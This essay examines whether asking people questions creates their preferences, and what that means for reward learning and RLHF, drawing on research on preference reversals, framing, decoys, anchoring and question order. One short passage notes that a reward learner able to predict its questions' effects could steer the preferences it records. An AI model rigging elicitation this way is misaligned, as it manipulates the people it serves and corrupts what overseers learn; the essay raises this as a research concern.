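# Whether any way of asking is neutral when preferences are constructed by being asked

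## Learning preferences by asking, and the idea that asking creates them

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. Economists do it when they survey residents about what a cleaner lake would be worth to them, and doctors do it when they talk a patient through a choice of treatments. Some AI systems now also ask people questions and use the answers to work out what to aim for. Those asking normally assume that the person already has a preference and that a careful question will reveal it.

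Since the late 1960s, psychologists have been collecting evidence against the assumption that people already have preferences before they are asked about them. People often seem to work out what they prefer while answering, and details of the question that should be irrelevant affect which preference they arrive at. If that is right, it is hard to say what a neutral question would be, and the problem is greater for a machine that picks its own questions.

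### How a reward learner uses answers

An AI system that pursues a goal needs a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Writing one by hand is difficult, so many systems infer it from what people say or do. Such a system is called a reward learner. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) formalize reward learning for robots. A person sees two trajectories, which are complete courses of behaviour the robot could follow, and picks one. They assume that the person prefers the trajectory with the higher total reward, which is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Only the person knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from the picks.

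The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have. Its response model, P(answer | question, reward), gives the probability of each answer to a question under each candidate reward function. Its questioning policy selects the next question based on the earlier questions and answers. In general, such a policy covers the wording and order of questions and the alternatives shown, although in the notation of Ellis and colleagues a question is just a pair of trajectories.

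When an answer comes in, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate by the probability that the response model gives to that answer, and then rescales so that everything sums to one. Over a series of questions this gives (with ∝ for "is proportional to"):

P(reward | answers) ∝ P(reward) × P(answer 1 | question 1, reward) × P(answer 2 | question 2, reward) × …

Suppose a robot that carries tea considers only two possibilities, that the person cares mostly about speed or mostly about spills. It starts at even odds. Its response model gives someone who cares about speed an 80% chance of picking the fast trajectory over the careful one, and someone who cares about spills a 20% chance. If the person picks the fast one, the odds in favour of speed rise to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second answer of the same kind raises them to 16:1, about 94%.

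The learner usually chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the one that should reduce its uncertainty the most on average. The tea question is worth about 0.28 bits, where one bit would settle the matter. A question on which the two sorts of person split 60–40 and 40–60 is worth only about 0.03 bits, so the robot would pass it over. Ellis and colleagues point out that this criterion can waste questions on telling apart reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. Their alternative chooses questions that pin down whatever the designer cares about, such as how the learned reward ranks trajectories. It beat the information-gain method by up to 85% at learning rewards that carry over to new settings. The alternative changes which questions are worth asking but keeps the same assumptions about what a question does to the person who hears it.

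In that picture, the reward function exists before any question is asked. The prior, P(reward), does not depend on the questions, so being asked something does not change what the person wants. The same reward appears in every factor of the formula, so the person has the same preferences when answering the twentieth question as when answering the first. Ellis and colleagues also assume that the answers are independent of one another given the reward, so an earlier answer cannot affect a later one except through the reward they share. They define success as a match between the learned reward and the true reward, which is the same whatever the questioning policy.

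These simplifications are openly stated, and they may be accurate enough for a robot arm reaching for a cup. The response model can even account for some influence of questions, since a designer could define "question" to include the wording as well as the trajectories and let the probability of each answer vary with the wording. But the formula cannot represent a question that changes the reward itself. That would require another term for the probability of each reward function after the question, given what the person wanted before it, if the person wanted anything in particular.

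### Reported preferences and constructed ones

Whether the missing term matters depends on what people are reporting when they answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 article, the standard statement of the constructive view, opens with a 1990 passage by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, and the second says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

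Tversky and Thaler matched each umpire to a view of preference. The umpire who calls them as he sees them treats a preference like body temperature, which exists as a fact that people read and report as best they can, possibly with some bias. The umpire who calls them as they are treats it like the multiplication table, which people simply know. On the third view, people commonly construct the preference while answering, and there was nothing to get right or wrong beforehand. Tversky and Thaler thought the research they had reviewed fitted the third view best.

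Reward learning depends heavily on how people arrive at their answers. If people know their preferences and state them accurately, almost any sensible response model will work. If they report their preferences with distortion, the designer has to learn how the distortion works, which is a hard but ordinary statistical problem. If they construct the preference while answering, the response model P(answer | question, reward) conditions on a reward that does not exist yet, and estimating the model more accurately will not solve this problem.

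*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) centers on procedure invariance, the assumption in theories of rational choice that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ranking of options. A companion principle, description invariance, says the same about equivalent descriptions of the options. Slovic explains procedure invariance with weights. To find the heavier of two objects, one can compare them on a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale, and the two methods agree. With preferences, choosing between two options is like using the pan balance, and rating or pricing each option is like using the sliding scale. These methods often disagree, as when people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the gamble they turned down.

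This troubled economists for a reason that also applies to reward learners. The standard theory represents a person's preferences as maximising a single quantity, utility. Slovic notes that this is possible only if the preferences are stable across equivalent descriptions and equivalent ways of asking. A reward function represents preferences in the same way. If a person's choices give one ranking and the prices they put on the options give another, there are two candidate reward functions for that person, and the definition of a reward function gives no basis for choosing between them.

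Slovic concluded from such failures that people often construct their preferences during elicitation, forming them as they answer rather than merely revealing them. People have no "master list" to consult, so they improvise. They may start from a salient number and adjust it, or go by whichever attribute seems most important. They may also ignore whatever the options have in common, or bring in a new consideration that strengthens one side and removes the conflict. Which of these they do depends on how complex the task is, how much time they have and what form the answer must take.

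The claim has limits that later summaries tend to leave out. Slovic wrote that preferences are "often" constructed, and he had in mind decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environmental policy. His argument doesn't imply that a lifelong tea drinker constructs a preference for tea each time someone offers it. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) order goods by how hard they are to price in dollars. Groceries are the easiest, because people have bought them so often that a price represents their preferences fairly well. Appliances, cars and homes come next, each a little harder than the last. Things like clean air and endangered species are the hardest, because people may feel strongly about them without having feelings that correspond to dollars.

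Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that people construct the preference, because distortion would also make the methods disagree. Two faulty thermometers can give different readings of the same temperature. Some researchers explained the disagreement this way. According to *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989), anomalies can arise from the way people express their inner experiences on different response scales, and a single model can relate one set of underlying preferences to choices, ratings and selling prices. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied how people chose between apartments and how they rated them. They argued that people change their strategies, or the weights they give to attributes, from task to task, while the underlying utilities stay constant.

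If they are right, part of the problem is tractable, since a designer with the correct model could infer something stable from the answers. But the stable part may not be enough for a reward learner. Suppose how much a person likes low rent and a short commute stays the same, but rent gets more weight when the person chooses between apartments than when they rate them. The ranking of apartments still depends on the task. To rank them, a reward function must include the weights as well as the likings, so somebody has to decide which task's weights belong to the person.

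The answers also do not show which method is at fault when two methods disagree. Some people price a gamble above a sum they would choose over it. Slovic warns that calling this "overpricing" only labels the direction of the mismatch, and does not mean that the choice is the true preference and the price is the mistake. A thermometer can be checked independently, but usually the only way to check an unfamiliar preference is to ask another question.

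A position between the extremes seems more plausible. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, observe that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, and say that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. Someone may clearly care about their children's health and about not being poor, but have no view on how much extra rent cleaner air is worth. Asking them makes them come up with a figure they did not have before.

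### What an answer can depend on

The idea that the questioner influences the answers is older than Slovic's article. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, called it an article of faith among people who study values that respondents have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questioning will elicit them. On that view, elicitation procedures are neutral and impose nothing beyond a choice of topic. They argued that when people do not know what they want, or have trouble working it out, the procedure may strongly shape the values it was meant to record. It can cause random error by confusing the respondent, or systematic error by hinting at a correct answer. It can also produce judgments that are too extreme, because a crisp question implies that a crisp opinion is expected. People who act on the recorded values may make decisions that are not in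 their interest, or lose sight of a half-formed view that needed more thought.

They recommended that questioners acknowledge their influence. When someone wants to learn what a person really feels about a difficult issue, they thought, there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure in which the questioner openly helps the respondent create values and put them into words. The questioner might also offer analytical tools to help the respondent see the issue from more sides. They cautioned that even the greatest care may leave basic inconsistencies, and that sometimes the sensible course is to admit that we do not know what we want and to act with that in mind.

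Gregory and colleagues took the recommendation further for surveys that put a monetary value on the environment. They argued that such a survey should work as a kind of tutorial, building the value as it elicits it, and that its designers should think of themselves as architects rather than archaeologists uncovering something already there. They accepted that if the value does not exist before the survey, no one can validate the survey by comparing its output with that value, so they proposed to defend a method by the quality of its process. Ellis and colleagues instead judge a questioning policy by its closeness to the true reward, which requires a reward that exists before the questioning.

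An answer can depend on three things. The first is a settled preference, which the person would bring to any fair version of the question. The second is noise, such as a lapse of attention, a misread option or a passing mood. The third is the question itself, including its wording, its place in the sequence and the form the answer has to take. A single answer can easily mix all three. Gregory and colleagues describe a study that asked people how many times better or worse a death from a given cause was than a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The multipliers were almost the same in both groups, with a correlation of 0.94 across 34 causes of death, so the dollar values they implied differed by a factor of about 100. People seem to have had fairly settled views on which deaths were worse, but the dollar amounts came from the question.

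A learner can deal with noise by asking more questions, because noise tends to cancel out. But if the question pushes answers in one direction, asking more in the same way makes things worse. In the example of the robot with the tea, suppose that the person has no settled view about speed and spills. The robot asks ten questions, each of which mentions how long the person has been waiting, and the person picks the fast trajectory eight times and the careful one twice. Every fast pick multiplies the odds by four and every careful pick divides them by four, so the robot finishes at 4,096 to 1 in favour of speed. If the ten questions had mentioned the carpet instead, the same person might have produced the same odds in favour of avoiding spills. In both cases the robot's arithmetic is correct, but it is nearly certain of a preference that its own questions created.

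A reward learner chooses which questions to ask. When people construct their preferences while answering, those choices help determine the preference the learner records. A learner that could predict this effect might steer the result, which is roughly what researchers mean when they call a learning process riggable. It is unclear what would make a questioning policy neutral when there may be no earlier preference for its results to match, and whether any policy could meet that standard.

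## How wording, order and the alternatives shown change answers

To test whether people construct preferences, psychologists change details of a question that should not affect the answer. They may ask for a price instead of a choice, describe the same outcome in different words, add an option that hardly anyone wants, mention an arbitrary number or swap the order of two questions. All of these changes can alter answers, but some of the effects replicate much better than others, and they do not all support the same view of what people have in mind before someone asks.

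### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-established effect concerns the form of the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with about the same average payout. In each pair, the P bet had a high probability of a small win, and the $ bet had a lower probability of a large win. In one pair, the P bet was a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, while the $ bet was a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

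If prices and choices measure the same preference, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students reported preferences just as strong in the pairs where they reversed as in those where they were consistent, so indifference alone doesn't explain the reversals.

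Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether carelessness could explain the pattern. In their model, each person has one true ordering of the two bets but sometimes misreports it, both when choosing and when pricing. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet, the observed answers determine p(1 − p), which came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in their three experiments. No value of p fits these results, because p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25.

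Their explanation was that people pricing an attractive bet start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets provides no such starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this explanation. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices, and the size of the possible wins affected prices but not choices. One participant said that looking at points when bidding and at odds when choosing "gave me two different perspectives on the problem."

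In the last experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Six still reversed in every pair where they chose the P bet, and five more did so in some pairs. The experimenters then interviewed 11 students and tried to talk them out of the reversals. They explained that someone with these preferences would buy the $ bet at a high price, swap it for the P bet and sell that back at a low price, losing points each time round. Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this "money pump." Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings.

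According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the effect as it applied to economics. They listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts, including the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to address them. The reversals persisted. They also appeared among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of those who chose the P bet in one typical pair put a higher price on the $ bet. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a report on research in Las Vegas, describes reversals even for bets that lose money on average. The effect does not depend on risk. When people considered pairs such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, they chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put the higher price on the later one 75% of the time.

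Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested more fully whether random variation could explain the reversals. Each of their 184 participants chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and various certain sums of money, and valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider. The values inferred from the choices against certain sums contradicted a person's usual choice between the bets in only 13 cases. The directly stated values did so in 118 cases, and in 117 of these the person usually chose the £12 bet but put a higher value on the £50 bet. Eighty-five people gave the £50 bet a median value above £12, the most the other bet could pay, yet chose the other bet all eight times.

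Carelessness is a poor explanation for these answers, because people who stated high values for one long-shot bet also stated high values for a similar one (rank correlation 0.92). But the values they stated for the £50 bet were only weakly correlated with the values inferred from their choices (0.17). On average, people valued that bet at £18.32 with the slider, while their choices implied a value of £6.55. Loomes and Pogrebna are agnostic about which figure reflects "true" preference. A learner that asked for only one kind of answer would not detect the conflict.

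### Describing the same outcome in two ways

The most famous experiment on wording is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. Program A, the certain one, was chosen by 72%. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the certain program 400 people would die, and under the risky one there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain program. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have answered differently under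 the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the shift with prospect theory, their model of decisions under risk, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain program. Similarly, 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. The wording changes the reference point, since people tend to start from 600 deaths when they read "saved" and from none when they read "die".

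The framing effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the Many Labs project's report, tested framing and 12 other psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. It found a clear framing effect, which later work puts at 53% to 67% of the original size. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry for the 1981 article, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, that lists four successful replications, two of which tested the disease problem itself.

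At least one study also did not find a clear framing effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gave 1,000 Americans a version of the problem about COVID restrictions in the autumn of 2020. Support for the certain option differed by only about 5 percentage points between the "saved" and "deaths" wordings, which could easily be chance. Gaines compared this result with 11 other estimates from the same year, most of which showed effects at least as large as the Many Labs one.

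Gaines also tried a third wording that gave both the lives saved and the deaths. Support for the certain option was slightly higher under this wording than under the "saved" wording and clearly higher than under the "deaths" wording, even though one might expect the fuller description to be neutral and produce a result between the other two.

A more basic objection is that the original descriptions are not quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) compared 18 ways of describing the options, some with only good outcomes, some with only bad ones and some with both. Mismatches between the descriptions explained part of the effect, but a considerable part remained when the descriptions were balanced. A follow-up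 with 1,697 people, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, confirmed this. Framing still shifted choices among the 477 who read complete descriptions of both options. Complete descriptions can therefore reduce the influence of wording, but are unlikely to eliminate it.

### Adding an option

Many theories of choice assume regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu cannot make people more likely to pick something already on it. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported violations of regularity. Their students chose between products such as beers, cars and restaurants, each described only by its values on two attributes, such as price and quality. The experimenters then added a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the originals (the target) but not clearly worse than the other. Few people chose the decoy,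 but the target became more popular.

In a study Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, 36% of people offered either $6 or an elegant pen took the pen. When the options also included a less attractive pen, 2% took it, and the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%.

A new option can also change choices by making an existing one a compromise, as Simonson showed in 1989. In an experiment he and Tversky reported in 1992, people split evenly between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240. When the experimenters added a top model at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and only 22% the cheapest. Among those who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the $240 model rose from half to nearly three-quarters.

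Unlike preference reversals, decoy effects have proved fragile. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that they typically do not occur when people experience the product, for example by tasting a drink, or when even one attribute is shown visually, as when hotel rooms are presented with a price and a photograph of their quality. Frederick and colleagues suggest that the effect may be limited to options described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. In 2022, *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* described the effect as one that had once seemed large and replicable but whose scope was now in doubt.

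Huber, Payne and Puto replied to their critics in 2014 that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse than the target and do not already have a strong preference between the other two options. This is a reasonable defence of the effect, but it partly supports the view that people have existing preferences, since a decoy has little effect on those who know what they want. It also suggests that a robot showing videos of two trajectories may be less likely to bias people's choices in this way than one showing a table of speeds and spill rates.

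Menus can influence answers even without a decoy. To measure attitudes to risk, researchers often have people choose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* (2019) compared two such series. One had evenly spaced amounts, with as many cautious options as risky ones, and the other had logarithmic spacing, which made the numbers of cautious and risky options unequal. The same people could seem to have opposite attitudes to risk depending on the spacing. Prospect theory predicts that attitudes to risk differ between low and high probabilities, and this difference appeared only with the logarithmic spacing. The researchers' choice of menu had created a result that others might attribute to the participants.

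### Starting from an arbitrary number

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that constructed preferences need not look inconsistent. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered 2 to 3.5 times as much as those in the bottom fifth. For the keyboard, the averages were about $56 and $16.

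The prices were sensible relative to one another. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. The same thing happened with unpleasant sounds. One group first said whether they would listen to a sound again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Both groups then stated how much they would want to be paid for listening to sounds of various lengths. Both wanted more for longer sounds, but the 50-cent group wanted about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40.

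Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. People may not know what an experience is worth to them, but they know that more of a bad thing is worse, so once they have settled on one price, they set the others relative to it. An economist who saw only one group's answers would draw an orderly demand curve and might reasonably infer stable preferences. A reward learner that checked a person's answers for contradictions would also accept them.

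Later studies have found weaker effects. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary anchors had little effect on the value people put on ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with sounds in 2014 and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. So we can't assume that any random number can triple what people will pay. The argument about consistency still holds, because it requires only that a starting point sometimes moves a whole set of answers together. The survey on causes of death that Gregory and colleagues describe is another such case.

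### The order of thoughts and the order of questions

In 2007 Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory to explain how questions could shape preferences. Their main example was a well-known puzzle. People who own a mug usually want more money to give it up than people without one would want in place of a mug.

According to query theory, a person valuing the mug answers a series of smaller questions from memory, one at a time, such as what is good about having the mug and what is good about having the money. Owners begin with the mug because keeping it is the status quo, while people without a mug begin with the money. Recalling reasons for one option makes reasons for the other harder to recall, so the first question yields more reasons. Owners therefore recall more reasons in favour of the mug and ask for a higher price.

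To test this, Johnson and colleagues had people type out their thoughts as they made up their minds and then classified each thought as favouring the mug or the money. They scored the order of the thoughts with the formula

2 × (median position of thoughts for the money − median position of thoughts for the mug) ÷ number of thoughts.

Someone who lists two reasons for the mug and then two for the money has median positions of 1.5 and 3.5, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 1, the maximum. Someone who lists the two money reasons first scores −1. Owners tended to think of the mug's advantages earlier and to list more of them. In the more important test, the experimenters had people list their reasons in the reverse of the natural order, and the gap between owners' and non-owners' prices disappeared.

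Elke Weber and colleagues, including Johnson, reported similar results the same year for decisions about whether to receive a gift certificate sooner or later. Much of the evidence for query theory comes from this group of researchers, so the theory has less independent support than preference reversals do. If the theory is right, a system that asks what someone likes about a plan before asking about their concerns influences their judgment of it.

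Order also matters between separate questions, as pollsters have long known. In a 1997 Gallup poll, about half of some 1,000 respondents said first whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was. The rest answered in the opposite order. Among those who gave a yes or no to both questions, the results were:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
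| Yes for Clinton, no for Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No for Clinton, yes for Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |

Clinton's and Gore's ratings each moved towards the other's when the question about the other man came first. Clinton's total rose from about 53% to 59%, and Gore's fell from about 76% to 67%.

Zheng Wang, Tyler Solloway, Richard Shiffrin and Jerome Busemeyer published a model of these order effects in 2014. It uses mathematics from quantum theory, though they do not suppose that anything quantum happens in the brain. The model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length one, and a "yes" to a question as a set of directions. The probability of a "yes" is the squared length of the arrow's projection, or shadow, on those directions. After a "yes," the arrow points along that projection, and the next question acts on this new arrow. Projecting onto two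 sets of directions in one order usually gives a different result from projecting in the reverse order, so in the model the order of the questions affects the answers.

The model makes a precise prediction for two questions A and B:

P(yes to A, then yes to B) + P(no to A, then no to B) = P(yes to B, then yes to A) + P(no to B, then no to A)

The share of people who give the same answer to both questions should not depend on which question comes first. If A and B are the projections for "yes" to the two questions, then 1 − A and 1 − B are the projections for "no". When question A comes first, the probability of two "yes" answers is the average value of ABA in the person's initial state, and the probability of two "no" answers is the average value of (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A). Projecting twice onto the same directions has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A. When the two expressions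 are expanded and added, the ABA terms cancel, leaving 1 − A − B + AB + BA. Swapping A and B does not change this sum, so the probability of matching answers is the same in either order.

In the Gallup poll, 77.9% of respondents gave the same answer about both men when the Clinton question came first (49.0% said yes to both and 28.9% said no to both). When the Gore question came first, 77.6% did (56.3% yes and 21.3% no). The total changed by 0.3 points, although the share saying yes to both changed by more than 7. Wang and colleagues found that this total stayed nearly the same in both orders across 70 national surveys. It can differ when a survey supplies new information along with the questions, as one poll about two baseball players did, because the model applies only when nothing except the first answer comes between the two questions.

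David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder showed in 2018 that models built on ordinary probability can produce the same equality, so we can't tell from the data how order effects arise. In particular, the data don't establish that people have no opinion until a question produces one, as the model in which answering changes the state might suggest. The equality does show that how often the two answers match can stay constant while individual answers shift, but this doesn't help a learner decide whether 53% or 59% of people really thought Clinton was honest.

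### Whether being asked has lasting effects

Asking a question can affect what a person does later as well as the answer they give, which matters for a system that goes on dealing with that person. In 1993, Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein compared households that had answered a question about their plans to buy a car with households that had not. About 3.3% of the first group bought a car in the following six months, against 2.4% of the second. Researchers call this the mere-measurement effect or the question-behaviour effect.

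Asking people about a behaviour probably has a small effect, on average, on whether they do it. In a 1987 study by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues, students who predicted whether they would vote were much more likely to turn out, but a larger replication in 2003 by Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich found no such effect. Reviews that pool many studies generally report a modest increase in the behaviour people were asked about. The increase does not have to mean that people want something new, because a question about cars may just remind them of a plan they already had. Either way, it is harder to check answers against later behaviour, because that behaviour is no longer independent of the question.

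Making a choice seems to affect preferences more directly. In 1956 Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to take home, and then rate all the products again. The second time, they rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. Many experiments reproduced this result, and for half a century psychologists took it as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

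Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in 2010 that the method would produce this pattern even if preferences never changed, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further evidence of what the person liked all along. Suppose someone rates two posters at 5 out of 10, but their true liking is 6 for one and 4 for the other. They choose the one they like more. If their second ratings are accurate, the chosen poster rises from 5 to 6 and the rejected one falls from 5 to 4. A researcher would record a spread of two points, although the person's liking had not changed. To demonstrate this, Chen and Risen had some people give both sets of ratings before choosing. Their ratings spread apart in the same way, and a choice they had not yet made could not have caused this.

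The objection invalidated much of the older evidence, but later studies still find the effect. In 2010 Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan had people choose between holiday destinations they could not see, so the choices could not reveal any existing liking. Afterwards, people still gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. A 2021 meta-analysis by Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman pooled 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they did not make, also support the effect. So answering a question can change a preference as well as express it, though by less than the older literature suggested.

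### The case for preferences that people discover

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later gave the best-known defence of the view that preferences exist before people are asked about them. According to his discovered preference hypothesis of 1996, people have consistent preferences but need practice to discover them. When a task is new, they respond impulsively and with little understanding. With experience, incentives and feedback, their choices begin to reflect what they want, and eventually they also take into account that other people behave rationally. On this view, many experiments on preference construction test people at the first stage, and researchers misread inexperience as a lack of preferences.

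Some of the evidence on reversals supports Plott. According to Slovic, two teams of economists finally made reversals disappear in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people who are penalized for inconsistency learn to be consistent, which they can do by changing their prices, their choices or both. To show that they had discovered a preference, an experiment would have to find that they reach the same ranking from different starting points. Ariely and colleagues ran a similar test with their unpleasant sounds, in which groups of people bid against each other over several rounds. Bids converged within each group, but remained different between groups that had started from different anchors.

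Simonson, whose own experiments had helped make the case for construction, argued in 2008 that researchers had taken the idea too far. He proposed that people also have inherent preferences, which are fairly stable dispositions to like or dislike things and can stay dormant until people encounter the right thing. Someone who has never eaten a mango has no opinion of mangoes, but the wording of the menu has little effect on whether they enjoy their first one. Simonson thought the design of the usual experiments favours construction, because participants compare unfamiliar options on a couple of numerical attributes and never experience what they choose. The failures of the decoy effect with real drinks and photographs are what we would expect if he was right.

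Experience seems to make preferences steadier. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) studied this with annoying noises because people don't have settled views about them. The 84 students earned points for listening to sounds that varied in loudness and length. During the first 20 trials, some students only read descriptions, some also heard the sounds, some made easy choices in which one sound was plainly the better deal, and some made hard choices with real trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices between pairs of new sounds and rated them all.

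In most groups, choices that contradicted the final ratings became less common as people went on. Among those who had begun by hearing sounds without choosing, the proportion fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that practice with hard trade-offs stabilized preferences fastest, although the planned comparisons of total contradictions between groups were not significant. People who had begun with easy choices were clearly more confident in their preferences than people who had begun with hard ones, even though their choices appeared less consistent. Asking people how sure they are is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether their preferences are settled.

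Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that people construct preferences when they are new to something and rely on more stable ones later. They compare first-time parents, who don't know whether to favour a heavy or a light pushchair, with a parent who has owned a heavy one and is certain that the next will be light. Their conclusion fits most of the evidence but leaves open whether the experienced parent has discovered a preference that was there all along or has kept one that early experiences happened to produce. In the second case, different early experiences might have led to a different preference.

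### Where construction is strong and where it is weak

The case that preferences are constructed is strongest when people must make a trade-off they have rarely made before, particularly if they must express it in an unfamiliar unit. Examples include pricing a gamble and weighing certain deaths against probable ones. The effects in these cases are large, and they persist despite payment, careful instruction and repeated asking in the same way. The case is much weaker for things that people have tried, or can taste or see, and for options they already hold a strong view on.

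People who construct an answer rarely make up all of it. Ariely's students disagreed widely about what a keyboard was worth, but hardly any of them preferred the trackball. The people with the mugs presumably all preferred more money to less. The question tends to affect how much of one good thing people would give up for another, or the point at which they find a risk worth taking, and a reward function needs these weights.

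This is a problem for a learner that picks its questions by expected information gain. It learns little by asking whether someone prefers fewer spills, since it can already predict the answer. It will tend to ask how many seconds of delay the person would accept to avoid one spill, which the person may never have considered.

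## How far human feedback to AI systems depends on how it is collected

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a chatbot's replies or pick the better of two. A reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

The people who give this feedback often face tasks in which they seem likely to construct their preferences as they answer. They judge texts they have never seen before on broad criteria such as helpfulness or harm, sometimes with a number from 0 to 100. Researchers have recently begun to test how stable these judgments are and how much they depend on how developers ask for them.

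### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have worked hard on combining ratings but done very little to check whether the ratings reflect preferences at all. They borrow a concept from public opinion research, the non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A non-attitude contains no information about what the person values, unlike a constructed preference, which the person forms by weighing real considerations while answering.

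Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response and would treat each differently. They think developers should train on genuine preferences and leave out non-attitudes or give them less weight. For constructed preferences, developers should ask better questions and interpret the answers cautiously. Measurement artefacts arise when a rater misreads the task or the task itself is faulty, so developers should fix the task.

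To see how consistent raters are, the researchers used two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

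There is reason to be cautious about both figures. An appendix gives a rate of about 55% for PRISM, based on 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the requests differ in ways that should affect the rating, such as how graphic a story the user wants.

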